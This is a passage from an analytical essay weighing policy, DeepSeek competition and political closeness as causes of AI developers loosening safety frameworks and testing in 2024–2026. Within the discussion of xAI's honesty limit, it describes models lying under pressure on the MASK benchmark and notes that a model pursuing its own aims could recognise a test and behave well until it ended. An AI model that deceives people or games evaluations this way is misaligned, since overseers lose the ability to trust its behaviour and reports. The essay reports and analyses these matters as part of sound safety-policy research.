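Anticipation of the policy turn is a poor explanation for Anthropic's revision, because the company could have waited three more weeks to learn who had won, with little downside. By publishing earlier, it risked weakening its promises just before the election of Kamala Harris, whose administration would probably have kept Biden's interest in AI safety. The revision's content doesn't suggest that Anthropic expected the government to lose interest either. In it, the company promised to notify the US government about more dangerous models, and to press for regulation if a rival's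 behaviour led it to lower its own safeguards. A simpler explanation for the timing is that the first policy had turned one year old in September and the revision grew out of a review of that year. Anthropic's board also had to approve any change, so the drafting must have begun some time before October.

The closure of OpenAI's AGI Readiness team is harder to assess. The resignation of the team's leader immediately prompted it. OpenAI's leaders might also have seen less need for a team that advised on policy if they expected less regulation, but that expectation is more likely to have come from the September veto of California's SB 1047 than from an election that had not yet been decided.

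Anticipating the policy turn may also have had a weaker, more general effect. A company that gave Trump an even chance of winning, and expected him to prevent strict regulation, had reason to discount the threat of such regulation by about half. This could have influenced long-term plans, such as how much to spend on preparing for future rules. It is much less likely to have affected whether OpenAI tested GPT-4o for one week or two, which sources attributed to a launch date.

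After 5 November, companies knew who would be president, so any loosening in the eleven weeks before the inauguration could have been a response to the expected policy turn, even though it came before the official start. Counting it as part of the earlier trend would make the policy explanation look weaker than it is.

### What the trend can and cannot show

Developers began loosening their safety practices in 2024, before the policy turn. This rules out the simplest version of the policy explanation, that they relaxed those practices only after Trump took office.

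The evidence of loosening in 2024 does not rule out an effect from the 2025 policy turn. Almost all of it comes from OpenAI and Anthropic, so the turn could have spread the loosening to other companies or sped it up at these two.

The trend might not have continued on its own. By the end of 2024, after public criticism on both issues, OpenAI had promised to allow more time for testing and had dropped its restrictions on former employees. European rules were due in 2025. These pressures might have reversed the trend that year if the US government had added to them. So even if practices loosened at the same pace in 2025 as in 2024, the policy turn could still have had an effect by removing support that would have helped slow the loosening.

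## Commercial competition and the DeepSeek R1 release

On 20 January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model about as capable as OpenAI's best public model and much cheaper. This gave American developers a serious competitor on the same day that Trump removed some of the government pressure on them by revoking Biden's executive order on AI. OpenAI's chief executive soon said that the company would bring some releases forward, but there is little evidence connecting R1 to shorter safety tests or late safety documents.

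### What DeepSeek released

R1 is a reasoning model, which means it works through a problem at length before answering. DeepSeek built it from V3, a general-purpose model released in December 2024. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes training an experimental version on problems whose answers a computer could check, such as mathematics and programming. The model tried each problem 16 times, and the training reinforced the attempts that scored above the average of the 16. Its score on a US mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, although nobody had shown it examples of human reasoning. The finished R1 scored 79.8%.

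The Center for AI Safety judged R1 comparable to OpenAI's o1 in mathematics, coding and scientific reasoning in *AI Safety Newsletter 47*. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of more than 3,000 expert-level questions, R1 scored 9.4% and o1 scored 9.1% in OpenAI's comparison, although R1 was tested only on the questions without images. OpenAI had released the full o1 less than seven weeks before R1 came out. An extra month of safety testing would use up most of a lead that short.

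Turning V3 into R1 cost the equivalent of $294,000, on top of about $6 million for V3 itself, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. Rival models are thought to have cost tens of millions. DeepSeek did not publish the $294,000 figure until September 2025, so the alarm in January was about the $6 million. The Center for AI Safety cautions that the $6 million covers only the computing power for training V3, not the full cost of developing it.

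It also says DeepSeek may have trained its models partly on output from OpenAI's models. DeepSeek's researchers denied that R1 had learned from reasoning examples produced by OpenAI models, but acknowledged that V3's training data included some AI-generated text from the web. Neither caveat made R1 less of a commercial threat, because it was much cheaper to run than o1 and anyone could download its weights.

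R1 came with weaker protection against misuse than a model available only through its developer's servers. Guo and colleagues rate its built-in safety as moderate, about equal to that of GPT-4o, and say it improves when DeepSeek adds risk controls. People who download the weights can leave those controls out or retrain the model to comply with harmful requests. DeepSeek added details about R1's safety during peer review, and *Nature* published the revised paper eight months after the model's release.

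OpenAI had a less careful rival in mind when it added a competitor clause to its framework in April 2025. But it had rated o1 only as a medium risk, so a comparable model would probably not have triggered the clause.

### Why the shared date is a problem

On 27 January, as the stock market reacted to the release a week earlier, Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI models, fell nearly 17% and lost more than $589 billion in market value, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia loses $589 billion in market cap*. It was the largest one-day loss ever for any company. By then DeepSeek's app had overtaken ChatGPT as the most downloaded free iPhone app in the United States. Fortune's *DeepSeek spells crisis for American AI companies* (2025) described the model as a possible threat to American dominance.

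Anyone who compares safety practices before and after 20 January will measure several effects at once:

change after 20 January = effect of the policy turn + effect of R1 + continuing trend

Suppose, with invented numbers, that average testing time fell from 20 days to 12 and that the trend from 2024 explains three of the eight lost days. The other five could be due to the policy turn, R1 or any combination of the two. Data on more of the later releases would not help separate them, because those releases all came after both events.

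We could instead date the competitive shock from 27 January, when the market fell. That would leave only one week between the policy change and the shock, which is too short to detect a change in testing.

### Did OpenAI bring releases forward?

In a post on 28 January, Sam Altman called R1 impressive for its price, said it was invigorating to have a new competitor, and added that "we will pull up some releases". Business Standard's *DeepSeek's AI model impresses, but OpenAI's Sam Altman promises better* (2025) reproduced the post. It is the most direct evidence that competition affected OpenAI's release schedule, and it does not mention government policy. But Altman also had reason to sound confident in public, because investors were questioning the value of American AI companies. By April, OpenAI had raised $40 billion at a valuation of $300 billion.

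He did not say which releases he meant. OpenAI launched two products in the next five days, and commentators linked both to DeepSeek.

The first was o3-mini, released on 31 January. The Center for AI Safety described it as OpenAI's response to R1, but OpenAI had chosen the date before R1 came out. Windows Central (2025) reports that on 17 January Altman thanked the outside researchers who had tested o3-mini for safety, and said that OpenAI had a final version and would release it in about two weeks. NDTV's *OpenAI Finalizes 'o3 mini' Reasoning AI Model Version, To Launch It Soon* adds that the company had planned to launch it by the end of the month. OpenAI therefore kept to its schedule, and neither R1 nor the policy turn can have shortened the outside testing that Altman mentioned.

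Deep research, which OpenAI launched on 2 February without a system card, is a better candidate. Techzine presented it as OpenAI's answer to DeepSeek and mentioned Altman's promise of faster releases. The delay in publishing the card, which OpenAI used partly for further testing, is consistent with an accelerated launch. A company in a hurry might well release the product to a small group of customers first and finish the remaining work afterwards, but a company could also plan a two-stage launch without being in a hurry.

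The original launch date would settle this, but it is not public. Axios reported that OpenAI's product chief, Kevin Weil, was due to show officials in Washington on 30 January some capabilities that the company planned to introduce by the end of March. Deep research was probably one of them, since it came out three days later. But 30 January was two days after Altman's promise, so OpenAI may already have accelerated its plan by then.

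OpenAI might also have brought o3 forward. It released the model on 16 April, eleven weeks after Altman's post, and some testers reportedly had less than a week to test it. But an early version of o3 had been running in deep research since 2 February. R1's release in January is therefore a poor excuse for giving testers so little time in April, unless the final version of o3 was finished just before release.

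OpenAI's releases became more frequent. The sixteen releases in the earlier comparison of system cards include three that OpenAI made in all of 2024 and five that it made between 31 January and 16 April 2025. One of the three in 2024 had no card on launch day, as did two of the five in 2025. The sample is small and selective, but it doesn't suggest that the faster pace made OpenAI much more likely to launch without a card.

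R1 also affected OpenAI's thinking about open models. Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is 'on the wrong side of history'* (2025) reported that Altman wanted a new open-source strategy after R1's release. Publishing a model's weights is riskier than hosting the model, because the developer can't take the weights back. If R1 pushed OpenAI toward publishing weights, it gave the company a reason to test those models more thoroughly, regardless of its effect on release dates.

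### Google's releases

Google released three versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro between March and June 2025. According to Fortune, it claimed that the first led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". Google published a model card for that version weeks later.

When the card appeared, Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called it "meager" and said its lateness and lack of detail were worrisome. Google told Fortune that any suggestion it had gone back on its commitments was "inaccurate", and that a more detailed technical report would follow with the final version. Competition is a plausible motive, because releasing an unfinished model to the public lets a company claim the lead sooner.

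In May, however, Google held back Deep Think, which it was testing and regarded as more advanced. In this mode, Gemini 2.5 Pro considers several hypotheses before answering. Google said in *Gemini 2.5* that it was taking extra time for "more frontier safety evaluations" and for advice from safety experts. It did not say how much extra time, and it may have had other reasons for waiting. Still, four months after R1's release and the start of the policy turn, a leading developer was delaying a release and giving safety as the reason.

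### Did DeepSeek shorten the tests?

Two summaries of the Financial Times report on OpenAI's testing mention DeepSeek. TechBriefly says that OpenAI wanted to keep its competitive edge, especially as open models from companies like DeepSeek gained ground. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* says the cuts came as competition from new Chinese companies increased. Neither summary attributes this point to a tester, so the outlets may have added it themselves. Other accounts of the story name only American rivals.

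R1 could still have affected safety practices indirectly. A cheap model that anyone can download puts pressure on every company that charges for a similar one, so R1 could have led Google and Meta to release models faster and OpenAI to hurry to keep up with them. But no published evidence links a particular cut in testing to R1.

### Competition before R1

OpenAI was already under competitive pressure in 2024. In December it announced that it was testing o3 and o3-mini. Reuters' *OpenAI finalizes 'o3 mini' reasoning AI model version, to launch it soon* (2025), published three days before DeepSeek released R1, described the announcement as a sign of growing competition with rivals such as Google's parent company, Alphabet. OpenAI also made a series of daily announcements that December, called "12 days of 'shipmas'", which included the full release of o1.

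The clearest case is GPT-4o, which OpenAI tested under its Preparedness Framework for a single week. OpenAI launched the model the day before Google's annual developer conference, a plausible but unproven reason for the rush. Ordinary competition between American companies, without a shock like R1, may therefore have been enough to produce one of the shortest test periods on record.

This weakens the case for R1 as a cause, as it does for the policy turn. So does the lack of any clear fall in METR's testing time after January 2025. We can't rule out an effect, but R1 seems more likely to have added to existing pressure than to have started it.

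### How DeepSeek entered the policy debate

R1 cannot have caused the first steps of the policy turn, though it could have influenced later ones. The Republican platform had promised to repeal Biden's executive order on AI six months before R1's release, and Trump revoked the order on the day R1 came out. He signed the replacement, which aimed for "global AI dominance", four days before the stock market fell.

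Politicians and companies soon cited R1. On 27 January Trump called it a wake-up call for American industry. Bloomberg's *OpenAI's Altman Urges US to Support AI Investment After DeepSeek* (2025) reports that on 30 January Altman told officials from Congress and the White House that the rise of DeepSeek showed "it's a really good thing" to push ahead with a $100 billion infrastructure venture between OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle. Trump had announced the venture on 21 January, before the alarm over DeepSeek, so Altman was defending an existing plan, and he was asking for investment rather than weaker safety rules.

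The connection to regulation became more explicit over the following weeks. In Paris on 11 February, JD Vance combined his attack on overregulation with a warning against cheap technology from authoritarian states. In its March submission on the AI Action Plan, OpenAI cited DeepSeek as evidence that America's lead was narrowing and asked for relief from the many AI bills in state legislatures. On 8 April, Julia Stoyanovich testified at a House subcommittee hearing called "DeepSeek: A Deep Dive" (*Testimony of Dr. Julia Stoyanovich*, 2025).

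*Winning the Race*, the plan the White House published in July, encouraged American companies to release open models, a natural response to R1's popularity. It also directed CAISI to evaluate Chinese models, including for political censorship. So fear of Chinese competition could justify more government testing as well as fewer rules, though the extra testing was for foreign models.

R1 also raised a more technical problem for regulators. Biden's reporting duty and California's vetoed bill both applied only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. We can estimate V3's total with a common rule of thumb, which is six operations for each active parameter and each token (word or part of a word) in the training data. V3 uses 37 billion parameters at a time, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

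6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

That is about a thirtieth of the threshold, and the extra training for R1 cost only about a twentieth as much as V3. R1 alarmed Washington, but neither set of rules would have covered it even if an American company had made it. *DeepSeek Lemon, It's Wednesday*, a commentary on the release, argues that this does not make such thresholds pointless, because developers with more computing power can also adopt DeepSeek's methods and will get better results from them. But R1 could still have weakened support for the old rules by making their thresholds seem pointless, even to people who did not care about a race with China.

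### Common cause or amplifier?

R1 may have been a confounder that separately pushed officials and companies towards speed. This could be true of the Action Plan, but not of the January revocation, which happened on the same day as R1's release and was not influenced by it. The shared date makes a before-and-after comparison just as unreliable, but the revocation could still have had an effect of its own.

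The dates are also hard to reconcile with the view that DeepSeek's release caused both the policy turn and the loosening. In April, OpenAI cut back o3's testing and released GPT-4.1 without a system card, and Google published its late model card. The Action Plan came out in July. Developers may have guessed what it would contain, but the policies already in force by April were mostly those that DeepSeek had influenced least.

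On the other reading, officials intensified the competition by treating AI as a race with China, so policy and competition were not separate causes. Companies also promoted the idea of a race with China, as OpenAI did in its submission.

This reading fits what companies and officials said to each other, but it explains the changes in testing less well. Altman promised faster releases in response to R1, two weeks before Vance spoke in Paris. The rivals that OpenAI's testers complained about were American, and talk of a race with China does not explain why OpenAI would hurry to beat Google. It could explain why nobody in Washington objected. The present evidence suggests that competition among American companies was the more likely cause of the short tests, that R1 added to the pressure, and that the government's language made the short tests easier to defend.

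### What would separate them

Later Chinese releases could help separate the effects of competition from those of policy. DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026, and American policy did not change that day. If developers shortened their tests in the weeks after V4, competition would be the more likely cause of any loosening in 2025 as well. However, companies may have become used to strong Chinese models by the time V4 came out.

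Looking at developers and products that R1 did not threaten would also help. A company that sells mainly to American government agencies faces little competition from DeepSeek, because those agencies are unlikely to buy a Chinese model. The policy explanation would be more likely if such a company loosened its practices as much as OpenAI did. It would also be more likely if OpenAI made equal cuts to the testing of its image or voice products, which R1 could not replace.

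The opposite case is a developer that competes with DeepSeek but depends less on the US government. Mistral, a French company known for open models, comes close. Its large fall in the Foundation Model Transparency Index favours competition over the policy turn as an explanation, but only slightly, because part of the fall may reflect changes in the index's methods.

Internal schedules would be the best evidence. For deep research, we would need the launch date and the number of testing days planned as of 19 January, 27 January and 2 February. If OpenAI moved the launch forward but kept the full testing time, R1 sped up the release without making OpenAI less careful. If the testing time shrank too, messages from those two weeks might show whether staff were worried about DeepSeek or had stopped worrying about regulators. Companies rarely publish such records, but lawsuits such as Musk's against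 OpenAI can make them public.

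## xAI and the test of political closeness

Even without internal records, we can look for a political cause by comparing companies. If developers loosened their practices because allies in government would shield them from criticism, xAI should have loosened its practices most, since its owner, Elon Musk, was closer to the president than the head of any other frontier developer. xAI has one of the worst safety records of the leading American companies, but its record was already poor under Biden, and it released Grok 4 without a system card five weeks after Musk and Trump had fallen out.

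### Musk's relations with the administration

From 20 January to the end of May 2025, Musk led the Department of Government Efficiency, a White House body that cut federal spending and staff. On 5 June he and Trump quarrelled in public over the president's tax and spending bill, and Trump threatened to cancel the federal contracts of Musk's companies.

xAI kept its government work despite the quarrel. In July the Pentagon announced a contract with xAI worth up to $200 million, the same ceiling as for Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. In September the government's purchasing agency agreed to offer xAI's Grok models to federal agencies for 42 cents per agency. Musk was back at a White House dinner by November, and in January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, said that Grok would run on the Pentagon's networks.

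| Period | Musk and the administration | xAI's safety record |
|---|---|---|
| January–May 2025 | Musk works in government | Publishes two draft frameworks, then misses its own deadline for a final one |
| June–August 2025 | Public quarrel | Releases Grok 4 without a card; publishes the card and a final framework on 20 August |
| September–December 2025 | Relations recover | Adds reviews and audits to the framework |
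| January–June 2026 | Pentagon adopts Grok | Scandal over sexualised images; removes numerical limits from the framework |

### From a draft to a final framework

xAI published its first draft framework on 10 February 2025, the opening day of the Paris summit. In it, xAI (2025) listed six tests of biological and cyber abilities but left every threshold blank, with an example number beside it. On a test of practical virology, for instance, the example was 15%, when expert virologists averaged 22.1% and the best models 35.4%. A second draft by xAI (2025), ten days later, was almost identical, except that Grok could now answer a dangerous request if the information was easy to find online.

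The draft applied only to future models "not currently in development". xAI began training Grok 4 around September 2024, according to a later data disclosure by the company, so the draft would not have covered its main release of 2025. In February, the Midas Project (2025) had already named xAI among the companies that had not fully kept their Seoul promises.

xAI also promised an updated version within three months, which meant by 10 May. Dataconomy's *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline* (2025) reported that it missed this date. The final version came out on 20 August, 102 days late. Musk was still in government for only about the first three weeks of that delay.

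The table follows some of the main provisions through four versions.

| Provision | February 2025 | August 2025 | December 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Future models only | Current models too | Current models too | Current models too |
| Outside red-teaming of safeguards | Promised | Not promised | Not promised | Not promised |
| Answers to restricted biology and chemistry questions | No limit | Fewer than 1 in 20 | Fewer than 1 in 20 | No number |
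| Lies on an honesty test | Example limit of 50% | Fewer than 1 in 2 | Fewer than 1 in 2 | No number |
| Telling the police about an imminent threat | xAI "would" | xAI "may" | xAI "may" | Incident reports when the law requires them |
| Publicising material changes to tests and limits | Promised | Not promised | Not promised | Not promised |

In August 2025, xAI replaced its commitment to use "qualified external red teams" with a general statement that it continually tests its models' resistance to attack (xAI, 2025). It still cited past assessments by outsiders but no longer promised future ones. It also dropped a sentence under which safeguards counted as adequate only if a model stayed within the stated thresholds.

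The August version of xAI's framework was the first with actual limits and the first to apply to models people were using. AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* calls the loss of the draft's thresholds the biggest difference between the two documents. That criticism is fair for dangerous abilities, since the August version has no threshold for them, but the change is less clearly a loosening because the draft's numbers were only examples and xAI had never put them into effect.

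### The honesty limit

The limit on lying was xAI's only numerical safeguard against losing control of a model. xAI measured lying with MASK, a benchmark that asks a model the same question twice, once neutrally and once under pressure to lie. In an example from AI Lab Watch, the model plays a zoo's marketing assistant and a tourist asks whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths. If the model tells the tourist yes but answers no when asked neutrally, it has lied.

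A model could stay within xAI's limit and still lie in almost half of these cases. Evasive answers don't count as lies, so the model need not be honest in the rest either. Grok 2, an older model, lied 63% of the time and was honest only 14%. AI Lab Watch's more basic objection is that the test measures whether a model lies under pressure from its instructions. If a model pursuing its own aims recognised the test, it could behave well until the test ended.

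xAI exceeded even this limit within about a week. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article for The Midas Project, reports that the company released Grok Code Fast 1 with a score of 71.9%. xAI argued that the threshold didn't apply because the model was for coding. Gallagher replies that loss of control is, if anything, a greater danger in a model that acts on its own, as coding models often do. The framework had no exception for coding models, although it did say that a release's benefits might outweigh the risk a particular benchmark had identified. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%, just inside the limit.

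### What the laws changed

xAI published its December version two days before California's law on safety frameworks took effect. xAI (2025) stated that it complied with the law and adopted its definition of catastrophic risk, which starts at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, instead of the previous 100 deaths. It added periodic audits by the staff responsible for each risk. It also added reviews before release, and before extensive use of a model inside the company. Musk's relations with Trump had recovered by then, so if political protection had been the main influence on the text, xAI would have had little reason to add any of this.

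In June 2026 xAI (2026) rewrote the framework using the terms of the EU's code of practice. It promised a full risk assessment at least once a year, covered harmful manipulation for the first time, and made an acceptable level of risk a condition of public release. But it removed the numerical threshold for acceptable risk, the names of the benchmarks it would use, and the section on public transparency. Although the new framework requires more procedure, outsiders would find it harder to show that xAI had broken it.

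Zhu found no published account of any of the four revisions, including the one in June 2026. By then California's law required large developers to publish a justification within thirty days of making a material change. Unless xAI published one that Zhu missed, it appears not to have met this requirement.

### Why Grok 4's card was late

xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 and published its card 42 days later. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, asked whether a card existed or would appear, and xAI did not reply. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, who advises the company, said that it had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results. Samuel Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, a competitor, called the lack of reporting "reckless".

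xAI never gave a public reason, but the card itself offers some clues. The company published it on the same day as the final framework, and its description of the safeguards refers to a list in that framework. xAI may therefore have held the card back until the framework was ready. It also had few people to do the work. AI Lab Watch describes only a few safety staff, and the Future of Life Institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team a year later.

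Another possibility is that the safeguards were not ready. According to AI Lab Watch, Grok 4 had no meaningful safeguards at launch and, even after the card came out, complied with a direct request for help making a nerve agent. xAI blocked such requests soon afterwards. An accurate card in July would have had to describe a capable model with very little protection.

The first version of the card also summarised tests by Britain's AI Security Institute, which had found that Grok 4 without safeguards posed a plausible risk of helping a non-expert make a chemical or biological weapon, as other leading models did. xAI deleted this passage a day or two later without announcing the change or updating the date on the card. It is unclear why, but the deletion concealed a foreign government's role in the testing, which Google had also been slow to disclose.

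xAI released Grok 4 without a model card while Musk and Trump were openly hostile, so the timing does not suggest that Musk was relying on the president's goodwill. A company that feared retaliation would have had reason to publish the card and avoid an easy criticism. However, Trump's threats concerned Musk's contracts, not xAI's safety practices, and no federal rule required a model card. Musk had lost political favour, but the quarrel did not restore the kind of pressure that might have made xAI publish on time.

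### Scandals over Grok's answers

In May 2025 Grok answered unrelated questions on X, Musk's social network, with claims about "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the model's instructions. In July, just before xAI released Grok 4, the version on X praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised and, unlike most of its rivals, published some of its revised instructions.

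Members of Congress wrote to xAI about the antisemitic posts, asking what safety testing it had completed before updating Grok and requesting answers by 11 August (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism*, 2025). xAI published its framework and card nine days after that deadline. The letter may have led xAI to publish them sooner, but no public evidence connects the two. The Pentagon, meanwhile, announced its contract with xAI within a week of the posts.

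A larger scandal followed in the first weeks of 2026, when users used Grok to produce sexualised images of real women, and in some cases of children. Britain's media regulator, California's attorney general and the European Commission opened investigations in January, and xAI restricted the feature. Hegseth announced the Pentagon's adoption of Grok in the same week the British and Californian investigations began.

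This is the best evidence that xAI enjoyed some political protection, since a scandal that brought investigations elsewhere did not slow its progress in Washington. But it is poor evidence that protection caused the failure, because the problem predated the reconciliation with Trump. Dataconomy had reported in May 2025 that Grok would undress women in photos on request. These scandals also provide little evidence about tests for weapons or cyberattacks. xAI attributed the May and July posts to changes in instructions, which a developer can make without releasing a new model.

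Investors were another source of pressure. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company and a large federal contractor, acquired xAI. WIRED reported on a letter from safety groups warning that xAI's record could complicate SpaceX's planned stock market listing.

### Other explanations for xAI's record

According to Nolan, xAI had also released earlier versions of Grok without publishing safety tests. Some of those came out in 2023 and 2024, when Biden was president, and xAI never joined his voluntary commitments. It published its first framework and its first model card in 2025. Both were late, but they made xAI's publication record slightly better across the policy turn.

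xAI's age is a better explanation for its weak starting point. Musk founded the company in 2023 and had to catch up with rivals that had spent years building safety teams. The Future of Life Institute gave failing grades to three companies in 2026: xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. All three date from 2023, and the other two, one Chinese and one French, had no friends in the White House. Three companies can't prove that youth was the cause, but xAI looks less unusual beside them than beside OpenAI.

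Musk's own views are a separate possible cause, though they are mixed. He has called AI an existential threat since 2014, and he supported California's SB 1047 when OpenAI and Google opposed it. But he has also argued that an AI trying to understand the universe would favour humanity because humans are interesting, and someone who believes this may see less need for elaborate tests and refusals. xAI's 2025 frameworks also present Grok's public use on X as a form of scrutiny, which lets the company find some problems after release that others would look for beforehand.

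Musk's views are also a potential confounder. His dislike of what he considers censorship brought him closer to Trump and made him want a chatbot with fewer restrictions. Grok could therefore have had loose content rules even if Musk had never worked in government.

### Anthropic, OpenAI and Google

Anthropic had the worst relations with the administration. In 2025 it opposed a federal ban on state AI laws and endorsed California's new law. That October, David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, accused it of spreading fear to get regulation that suited it. Early in 2026 the Pentagon demanded permission to use Anthropic's Claude models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop its limits on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. The Pentagon formally designated the company a supply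 chain risk in March, and Anthropic sued.

Anthropic removed its pause commitment on 24 February, three days before Trump's order. Political protection can't explain this, because the company had none. It also seems unlikely that Anthropic was trying to placate the government, because the Pentagon's objections were to two other limits, which the company kept. Anthropic had also weakened its framework in 2024, under a president it got on well with.

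OpenAI and Google fall between the two. OpenAI's chief executive stood beside Trump at the announcement of its infrastructure venture in January 2025, while the Justice Department pursued two antitrust cases against Google. Both companies had disputes over their frameworks in February 2026, the same month as Anthropic's revision. The disputes concerned OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex and an update to Google's Deep Think. The updated Deep Think scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro.

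Google's framework calls for new evaluations after a material increase in performance. Gallagher reports that a spokesperson first said the evaluations of the older model still applied, and later said Google had done additional ones. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on this new model, which is plausible but unconfirmed.

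The last column of the table uses Zhu's counts for revisions since January 2025.

| Company | Relations with the administration | An example of loosening | Weakenings as a share of changes to existing commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | Closest, except in mid-2025 | No promise of outside red-teaming | 65% |
| OpenAI | Cooperative | No card for GPT-4.1 | 94% |
| Google DeepMind | Mixed | Late card for Gemini 2.5 Pro | 58% |
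| Anthropic | Increasingly hostile | No pause commitment | 93% |

### What four companies can show

Changes to the written frameworks do not follow the order that political closeness predicts. Anthropic's were almost as one-sided as OpenAI's, and xAI's were more balanced, but xAI had made few firm promises and so had less to weaken. System cards fit the prediction better. Anthropic published its card for Claude 4 on time, while the other three companies each had a late or missing card in 2025. But in 2024 Anthropic had also been on time and xAI had published no cards, so some of this difference existed before the policy turn.

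Even a perfect match would be weak evidence. Four companies can be ranked from most to least loosened in 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways. If OpenAI and Google tie in the middle for closeness, 2 of those rankings match the prediction, with xAI first and Anthropic last. Chance alone would produce a perfect match one time in twelve. We would also have to choose among several measures of loosening, and one of them could easily match by luck.

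The prediction also has to be fixed in advance for the comparison to be a test. If an analyst can say that xAI loosened its safety practices because it had protection, and that Anthropic did so because it lacked protection and needed to please officials, then political closeness can explain any result.

Anthropic weakened an important commitment without having friends in the administration, which is enough to refute the claim that a developer needed such friends to do so. The comparison is much weaker evidence on whether closeness made xAI somewhat more careless than it would otherwise have been. The Future of Life Institute moved xAI from fourth to seventh place in its 2026 ranking, after relations with Trump had recovered, which is at least consistent with such an effect.

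The comparison also cannot reveal an effect that all four companies shared, such as one caused by the end of the reporting duty or by strict federal law becoming less likely.

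## Anthropic's removal of its pause commitment and the reasons it gave

When Anthropic removed its pause commitment on 24 February 2026, it listed "an anti-regulatory political climate" as one of three reasons. No other frontier developer has said as clearly in public that politics influenced its safety framework. This only partly supports the policy explanation, because Anthropic was mainly describing regulation that had never been adopted, not regulation that Trump had withdrawn, and its staff had been discussing a change of this kind since January 2025.

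### What the policy required before

Anthropic's policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-3 included filters against misuse and protection of the model's weights from criminals and other attackers without state backing. ASL-4, which Anthropic never defined in detail, would also have had to keep out state-backed hackers. Each capability threshold had a matching level. If tests could not show that a model was safely below a threshold, Anthropic would treat the model as having crossed it.

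In the last version before the rewrite, Anthropic still promised not to train or release a model that could cause a catastrophe unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. But if ASL-3 safeguards were not ready, the company could rely on interim measures that reduced the risk to an acceptable level. It could also lower its safeguards under the escape clause on rivals, which it had widened in October 2024.

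### Two smaller changes in spring 2025

Anthropic published version 2.1 of its Responsible Scaling Policy on 31 March 2025, ten weeks after Trump's inauguration. The new version added a threshold for models that could substantially help the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states. It also dropped a 2023 promise to define each level of safeguards by the time Anthropic's models reached the level below. Instead, Anthropic would reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. Anthropic said it made this change because dangerous capabilities do not naturally arrive in neat levels.

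The dropped promise became an issue on 22 May, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model with ASL-3 safeguards. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* pointed out that the company still had not publicly defined ASL-4. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated", and Anthropic later added that its current policy contained thresholds for ASL-4. Obsolete replied that the original promise had also covered specific tests to warn that a model was approaching those thresholds. The word "quietly" in the title is only partly fair, because Anthropic had recorded the change in the policy's changelog and in a marked-up copy, though not in the summary on its website.

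Version 2.2 followed on 14 May, eight days before the release of Claude Opus 4, and narrowed the ASL-3 security requirement. The requirement had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state. It now excluded all sophisticated insiders, so Anthropic no longer had to protect the weights against theft by a skilled employee. Anthropic called this a minor revision. It argued that dangerous misuse would involve large numbers of people, who were more likely to get around a model's safeguards than to obtain stolen weights, and that few employees could carry out such a theft.

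That argument is plausible, but it would have been equally true months earlier. Holden Karnofsky, who later led the work of rewriting the policy, recalled that some staff had expected ASL-3 to stop even technical employees with authorised access to the weights. He considered this unrealistic in the time available. Anthropic may therefore have relaxed a requirement it could not have met by the launch date. Its published reasons for both spring revisions were technical and did not involve the government.

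### What version 3.0 put in its place

Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The table compares three of the main thresholds, whose definitions differ slightly between the versions.

| What a model could do | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0: Anthropic's own plan | Version 3.0: recommendation for all developers |
|---|---|---|---|
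| Help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons | ASL-3 safeguards | Maintain or improve ASL-3 safeguards | A strong argument that individuals and small teams cannot use the model for catastrophic harm |
| Help expert teams make new and far worse weapons | ASL-4 safeguards expected | Apply ASL-3 safeguards to more kinds of use, and advise governments on the threat | Similar safeguards that also hold against well-resourced attackers |
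| Dramatically speed up AI research | At least ASL-4 security | Research on better security, central records of critical development work, and tests of the model's behaviour | A strong argument that neither foreign states nor the developer's own staff could use the model for catastrophic harm |

Williams and Freund observe that Anthropic used to start with demanding safeguards and could lower them if rivals did less. It now starts with more modest safeguards and will raise them if rivals do more or if it has a clear lead.

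Anthropic still promises to delay development or release in two situations, both involving a model that could dramatically accelerate AI research. In the first, Anthropic has a clear lead over every competitor. In the second, there is strong evidence that all competitors with such models have catastrophic risk under control, and Anthropic will not release its own until it is at least as careful. These conditions fit the argument that a pause makes sense only if rivals cannot exploit it. But the company acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell whether they apply.

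The new policy also requires Anthropic to publish two kinds of document. In a Frontier Safety Roadmap, the company sets goals that it calls ambitious but achievable, and it grades its own progress. By April it had met two of the goals, including launching research projects on unusually strong security. In Risk Reports, due every three to six months, it assesses the overall danger from its models, including some that only its staff can use, and explains why the benefits justify the risks. If Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that other companies' models already pose, its board must approve the report.

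Outside review is required only when a report covers a model that could dramatically accelerate AI research and Anthropic has redacted the public version so heavily that readers could not judge its conclusions. Anthropic said it was already running trial reviews without waiting for those conditions to be met.

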